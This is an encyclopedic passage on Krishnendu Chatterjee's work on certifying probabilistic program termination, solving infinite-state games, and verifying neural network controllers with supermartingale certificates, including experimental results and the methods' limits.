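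A program with nested loops may have no single RSM even if it stops with probability 1. Suppose a program has an outer counter x and an inner counter y, and y tends to fall as in the first example. Whenever y reaches 0, the program lowers x by 1 and lets an adversary reset y to any whole number. The program stops when both counters are 0. This happens with probability 1, but the adversary can make the expected time arbitrarily long, so no single RSM exists. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017), which Chatterjee co-wrote, instead uses a list of functions ordered by priority. At each step one function must fall in expectation, those before it must not rise, and those after it may change in any way. The pair (x, y) meets these conditions.

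For programs with linear arithmetic, an algorithm can find such lists in polynomial time. Linear lists still do not work for the gambler's game, for the same reason that linear RSMs do not. The original definition also required every function in the list to be nonnegative at all times, and *On Lexicographic Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2021) relaxed this condition.

### Programs that may never stop

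Some probabilistic programs stop with probability less than 1. For example, a program might stop when a counter reaches 0. If the counter starts at 1 and each step raises it by 1 with probability 3/4 or lowers it by 1 with probability 1/4, it reaches 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise drifts upwards forever. To prove bounds on such probabilities, Chatterjee and his co-authors introduced stochastic invariants in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016). A stochastic invariant is a condition together with an upper bound on the probability that the program ever violates it, whereas an ordinary invariant always holds.

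For this counter, one possible condition is x < 5. The function 5 − x falls by 1/2 per step in expectation, so with probability 1 the counter either reaches 0 or violates the condition by reaching 5. It reaches 5 first with probability 0.669, so the program stops with probability at least 0.331. Replacing 5 with a larger number brings this bound as close to 1/3 as desired, but never exactly to 1/3.

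In *Sound and Complete Certificates for Quantitative Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2022) proved that this kind of argument always exists, up to an arbitrarily small margin that the counter shows is unavoidable. But no algorithm can find such an argument for every program, because termination is undecidable even for programs without randomness. Their algorithm uses templates, so it is complete only relative to the functions the templates can express.

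The 0.669 above also needs a proof. A nonnegative supermartingale that is at least 1 wherever the condition fails can serve as a certificate, because its starting value bounds the probability of a violation. A linear template gives no useful bound for the counter. The counter tends to rise, so a linear supermartingale cannot increase with x. If it is at least 1 at x = 5, it is also at least 1 at the start.

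Later work by other researchers made it possible to certify more of the properties that are true. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) uses stochastic invariants in its rules for bounding the probability of stopping. Abate and Ichtchenko extended complete rules for stopping with probability 1 to all omega-regular objectives, for systems that have countably many states and involve chance but no adversary.

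The methods that bound running time can also bound a program's use of memory, energy or money. *Bounded Expectations* (2017), by other researchers, presented the first automatic analysis to produce formulas for a probabilistic program's expected resource use, and tested it on 39 programs. In a 2024 paper, Chatterjee, Amir Kafshdar Goharshady, Tobias Meggendorfer and Žikelić allowed resource use to be negative, as when a program releases memory, provided that the total for every run stays above some fixed limit. They also bounded the probability that the total exceeds a given budget, even when the expected total is infinite.

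### Games with infinitely many states

*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) applies template-based search to graph games with infinitely many states. In these games, which involve no chance, one player, REACH, tries to bring the game to a target and the other, SAFE, tries to prevent it. Each state consists of the values of several real-valued variables. Chatterjee's ERC Consolidator Grant partly funded the work.

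Their ranking certificate is a function f whose value at the start of the game is at least 0. Wherever f is nonnegative and the game has not reached the target, every move by SAFE must lower f by at least 1 without making it negative, and REACH must have at least one move that does the same. REACH wins in at most f(start) moves by always choosing such a move.

The completeness theorem for this proof rule applies only if SAFE has finitely many choices at each step, though the paper's abstract calls the rule sound and complete. Suppose SAFE names any number and REACH then subtracts 1 repeatedly until the result is negative. REACH always wins, but no finite f(start) is large enough for every number SAFE might name. Restricting SAFE's choices to a bounded range does not help, because if SAFE instead picks a step size between 0 and 1, it can make the game last as long as it likes by picking a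 small enough step.

The algorithm chooses polynomial templates for both f and REACH's strategy, eliminates the "for every state" quantifier with Farkas' lemma or a Positivstellensatz, and passes the result to a solver. If the variables stay in a bounded region, the algorithm finds a polynomial certificate and a polynomial strategy whenever both exist, provided the templates' degree is high enough. For a fixed degree, the running time is less than exponential.

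The main test was a standard puzzle with five buckets in a circle. On each turn a stepmother pours in one litre of water, divided as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows, which she can force whenever the capacity is below 2 litres. She keeps equal amounts in two non-neighbouring buckets, so Cinderella can empty only one of them. The other holds 1/2 litre after the first turn, at least 3/4 after the second and at least 7/8 after the third. If the capacity is 1.8 litres, she can then make that bucket overflow by pouring the whole fourth litre into it.

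Chatterjee and colleagues compared their tool with two others, GenSys and rpgsolve, with a limit of five minutes. The times are in seconds, and each column is for one bucket capacity:

| Tool | 1.5 litres | 1.7 litres | 1.9 litres | 2 − 10⁻¹⁰ litres | 2 − ε litres, for every ε > 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GenSys | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
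| rpgsolve | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Timeout | Not supported |

The last column shows the new result, since one strategy covers every capacity below 2. The tool also solved a non-linear version of the puzzle at each fixed capacity, where both competing tools failed, but it timed out on the general case.

A second test involved a robot that mixes two chemicals while a fault leaks up to 0.2 litres of each into the mixture after every move. The new tool solved it in 44 seconds, and GenSys ran out of time. The paper's text gives the goal as 10 litres with at least 10 per cent of the first chemical, but its formula requires more than 90 per cent. The robot adds at most one litre per move, so the fault could keep the first chemical below 90 per cent by always leaking 0.2 litres of the second. The tool presumably solved the 10 per cent version.

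The new tool describes REACH's strategy with a single polynomial for each variable, while some earlier methods can switch between formulas in different regions. The stepmother's strategy needs such a switch for her final pour. The tool avoids the switch by counting any position from which she can win in one move as already won, so a single linear formula is enough for her other moves. A game that needs switches throughout could require polynomials of very high degree. Neural networks can represent functions with switches more flexibly, but the conditions on them are harder to check.

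## Verifying neural network controllers

The strategies in Chatterjee's research on games come with a proof that they work. Engineers now often use reinforcement learning to produce controllers instead. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and reading the weights seldom reveals what the controller will do in a new situation. A controller that performs well on average can still fail in a case that never came up in training.

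In 2019 Chatterjee and his co-authors used graph games to correct a learned controller while it runs. From 2021 they used supermartingales to prove in advance that a controller reaches its goal with at least a stated probability.

### Correcting a controller while it runs

In *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games* (2019), Guy Avni, Roderick Bloem, Chatterjee, Henzinger, Bettina Könighofer and Stefan Pranger put a device called a shield between a learned controller and the system it controls. At each step the shield reads the controller's command and a simplified description of the system's state, then passes the command on or replaces it. The designer sets one penalty for bad behaviour by the system and another for overruling the controller, and chooses how to weigh the two.

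Finding the best shield means solving a stochastic game with long-run average costs. One player chooses the controller's commands to raise the average cost, the other chooses the shield's actions to lower it, and the system responds at random. The game assumes the worst case by treating the network as an opponent, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about its weights. Memoryless strategies are optimal in these games, so the finished shield is a lookup table.

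In the main test, a neural network controlled simulated traffic lights, and a shield at each junction counted the cars waiting in each of four directions, up to a cap. The shield's table had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the network. In one run the controller worked well for about half the simulation, then got stuck with the main road on red, and traffic across the city froze. A shield that changed only 20 commands kept the traffic moving. When the two penalties were suitably balanced, a shield also reduced waiting times in the kind of traffic the network was trained on, which Avni and colleagues had not expected from such a simple device.

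The shield is optimal only for the simplified model. As the paper acknowledges, its guarantees imply nothing about the real system unless someone establishes how closely the two match. The traffic results therefore show only how the shield performed in tests.

### From programs to control systems

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) extended ranking supermartingales (RSMs) from programs to control systems. Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, who was Chatterjee's doctoral student, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Chatterjee and Henzinger.

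The state of a control system is a list of real numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. At each step

next state = f(state, action, noise),

where the controller picks the action and the noise is random. Reaching a target region takes the place of a program's stopping, so an RSM V, which falls in expectation at every step outside the region, proves that the system gets there with probability 1 and limits the average time it takes.

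Control theorists already had certificates of this kind, called Lyapunov functions, but the usual version for random systems must equal exactly zero throughout the target region. A trained neural network can hardly meet that condition, and RSMs do not require it. The group's earlier methods for finding RSMs did not apply because they rely on linear or polynomial formulas, while the controller is a neural network and the pendulum's equation contains a sine. Lechner and colleagues therefore made V a neural network too.

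### Training a certificate and checking it

Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, survey the resulting method, in which a learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner trains a controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering an unsafe region.
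2. It trains the certificate network V, usually adjusting the controller at the same time. Training penalises V for breaking its conditions at any state on a finite list.
3. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the conditions there, with a margin to cover the states between grid points.
4. If the check fails at some states, the verifier adds these counterexamples to the learner's list and the loop returns to step 2. If it fails nowhere, the proof is complete.

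The learner can use any shortcut, since the proof depends only on the final check. If time runs out before the check succeeds, the result is "unknown", which does not mean that the controller is unsafe.

The hardest condition to check is that V falls in expectation. Noise makes many next states possible, and nobody knows a general formula for the average of a neural network's output over them. Sampling can only estimate this average. Suppose V is 1 now and will next be 0.9 with probability 0.999 or 201 with probability 0.001. Its expected next value is about 1.1, so V rises in expectation. But 1,000 random samples miss the rare outcome more than a third of the time, and the sample average is then 0.9, which looks like a fall. More samples make this error less likely but never impossible. The method therefore uses samples for learning, where such errors are tolerable, but not for verification.

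The verifier instead divides the range of the noise into small cells. It computes an upper bound on the next value of V for each cell, multiplies each bound by the cell's probability and adds up the results. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network's layers rather than single numbers. If x and y both lie between 0 and 0.1, for instance, then x − y lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Such a bound is always valid but can be loose. If y always equals x, the difference is 0, but interval arithmetic still gives the wider range because it doesn't account for how x and y are related. Smaller cells give tighter bounds. Lechner and colleagues found that, at 100 random states of the pendulum, the computed bounds approached the averages of large samples as the number of cells grew.

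This deals with one state at a time, and there are infinitely many. To cover the rest, the verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be these constants for the certificate, the controller and the system, and suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to such a state changes V by at most τ·L_V. It also changes the controller's action by at most τ·L_π, so the next state moves by at most τ·L_f·(1 + L_π), and the expected next value of V changes by at most L_V times that. If V falls at every grid point by more than

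τ · L_V · (L_f · (1 + L_π) + 1),

it therefore falls at every state in between as well.

If L_V is 2 and the other two constants are 1, the margin is 6τ, or 0.06 for τ = 0.01. A certificate that falls by 0.05 at some grid point fails this check even if it is valid, but it passes at that point if τ is reduced to 0.005, which lowers the margin to 0.03. Training also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because smaller ones allow a coarser grid.

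### Reaching a target and avoiding danger

An RSM shows that a system will reach its target but not that it stays out of danger on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for both, the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least p, a continuous function V must meet four conditions:

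- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), it falls in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

For p = 0.9, V is at most 1 at the start and must reach 10 before the system can be in an unsafe state. Let q be the probability that V ever reaches 10. Since V is never negative, stopping the process when V reaches 10 gives V an expected value of at least 10q. That expected value cannot rise above its starting value of at most 1, so q is at most 1/10. The expected decrease of ε at each step also ensures that, with probability 1, either the system reaches its target or V reaches 10. The system therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 9/10.

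Raising the guarantee from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the required level from 10 to 100. V must then increase more steeply towards the unsafe states, which usually means a larger Lipschitz constant and a finer grid. The method cannot give a guarantee of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe region, because the required level, 1/(1 − p), becomes infinite.

### Staying in a region

The 2021 paper on RSMs assumed that the system could not leave its target region after entering it. This is a strong assumption for a pendulum that random pushes can knock away from upright. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues removed it in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022). Their certificate is a function V with an inner zone where V is at most some number M. Outside the inner zone, V must decrease in expectation at each step. Outside the whole target region, V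 must be at least M + L_V·Δ + δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, Δ is the furthest the system can move in one step, and δ is positive.

One step out of the inner zone raises V to at most M + L_V·Δ. To leave the target region from there, V must rise by at least another δ, although it tends to fall. By the same argument as for the level of 10, the probability of such a rise is at most (M + L_V·Δ)/(M + L_V·Δ + δ). With M = 1, L_V·Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, this bound is 0.75. The system always returns to the inner zone, so the probability that it leaves the region ten times is at most 0.75^10, or about 0.056. The probability that it leaves infinitely often is 0, so the system eventually stays in the region for good.

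### Early results on small systems

The tasks in these three papers all have only two state variables. One is a linear system with limits on the control force, another is the pendulum, and the third involves steering past two obstacles. The controllers are networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

| Proved property | Task | Proved probability | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches a region it cannot leave | Linear system | 100% | 559 seconds |
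| Reaches a region it cannot leave | Pendulum | 100% | 176 seconds |
| Reaches a target and avoids an unsafe region | Linear system | At least 93.3% | Limit of 3 hours |
| Reaches a target and avoids an unsafe region | Pendulum | At least 92.1% | Limit of 3 hours |
| Reaches a target and avoids an unsafe region | Collision avoidance | At least 90.4% | Limit of 3 hours |
| Eventually stays in a region it can leave | Linear system | 100% | 3,660 seconds |
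| Eventually stays in a region it can leave | Pendulum | 100% | 2,619 seconds |

The reach-avoid figures are lower bounds, and the true probabilities may be much higher. In the linear task, every starting state was within 0.05 of the target, while the unsafe states were more than 1.1 away from the starting states. A bound of only 93.3 per cent on such an easy task suggests that the proven bound is well below the true probability. Žikelić and colleagues also tried training an ordinary RSM first and then deriving a safety bound from it. The new certificate clearly improved on this method, which gave 83.4 per cent for the linear system, 47.9 per cent for the pendulum and no bound for collision avoidance.

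They then tested whether the loop could repair poor controllers that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. When the loop could not change the controller, it found no certificate for any task. When it could, it proved 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

The 100 per cent results for regions that the system can leave are weaker than they look, because the specified region covered about 97 per cent of the state space for the linear system and 98 per cent for the pendulum. As stated, the property requires only that the system eventually stop entering the two narrow strips outside that region, although the certificates also imply smaller regions in which it settles.

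### Dividing a long task

In 2023, Žikelić, Lechner, Abhinav Verma, Chatterjee and Henzinger took on a longer task in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. An agent has to cross a square of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while noise disturbs every step. The usual loop could not certify a controller for the whole trip. The researchers then split the trip into shorter ones between the centres of rooms, gave the loop up to four hours for each, and found a complete route made up of three certified controllers.

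The proved probabilities included 75.1 per cent for a trip from the starting room to a neighbouring one and 61.5 per cent for a trip two rooms long. The guarantee for a route is the product of the guarantees for its parts, so three parts at 75 per cent each would guarantee only 42 per cent. In the simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, none of the three controllers hit a wall, so here too the low figures probably result more from loose bounds in the proofs than from real danger.

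Small losses in the guarantee compound over several trips, so the paper also tightened the bound for a single trip. V can rise by only a limited amount in one step, so the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, and V shrinks in expectation by a factor γ < 1 at each step. This multiplies the old bound on the probability of failure by γ^N. In the paper's example, with γ = 0.99 and a level of 100 for unsafe states, the guaranteed probability of success rises from 0.99 to nearly 0.999.

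### Assumptions and scale

These guarantees all apply to a mathematical model. The verifier needs the function f, a Lipschitz constant for it and the probability distribution of the noise. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that most models are imperfect approximations based on observed data, and use the noise to represent this uncertainty. This works if the model's errors behave like independent random disturbances. The proof does not cover a systematic error, such as a worn motor that always pushes 5 per cent too weakly, unless the model includes it.

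The method also relies on the assumptions that the state space is bounded and that no step leads out of it. The designer must describe the target and the danger as sets of states, which is easy when the danger is a wall but much harder when it is careless driving.

The most serious practical limit is the number of state variables. A uniform grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. The grids used were finer. For the linear system, Ansaripour and colleagues used a spacing of 0.0007 on a square 1.4 units wide, or about 2,000 cells per axis and 4 million in all. In four dimensions, the same number per axis would give 16 trillion cells. The size of the controller matters much less because the amount of computation grows only in proportion to it. The method can handle networks as large as those typically used in reinforcement learning for such tasks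 at the time.

One remedy is to start with a coarse grid and split only the cells where the check fails. In four dimensions, 20 cells per axis make 160,000 cells. If 1 per cent of them need splitting into five along each axis, that adds a million smaller cells, compared with 100 million in a uniform fine grid. This advantage disappears if most cells need splitting. The reach-avoid experiments used only one level of splitting. Dividing a task into parts, as in the nine rooms, makes long tasks easier but does not reduce the number of state variables.

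Other certificates could extend verification to more properties. Chatterjee and colleagues hypothesize that the loop works on bounded state spaces for any certificate whose conditions compare values or expected values of Lipschitz continuous functions. Abate and Ichtchenko's rules for omega-regular objectives do not cover a pendulum, whose angle and speed vary continuously. Chatterjee's 2026 method for infinite-state games needs no grid, but it cannot replace the loop for neural controllers in noisy systems because it does not handle randomness or neural strategies.

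### Published statements on safety

Chatterjee's published remarks on the safety of learned systems come from these joint papers, which concern controllers for physical systems and do not discuss wider AI risks or governance. Lechner and colleagues call certifying the safety of learned controllers a fundamental challenge for their use in safety-critical applications such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare. In the 2023 survey, Chatterjee and colleagues write that such uses require "safety assurances". They object that most safety-aware reinforcement learning only tries to make accidents less likely in practice, and add that it is also hard to trust a neural network because it is difficult to explain what it does.

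The 2022 paper on reach-avoid guarantees ends with a comment on the work's effects on society. Žikelić and colleagues say they know of no potential negative impacts, since AI safety and formal verification aim to prevent undesirable behaviour. This reasoning is a little hasty, because the method can certify a controller for any target its user chooses, including a harmful one.
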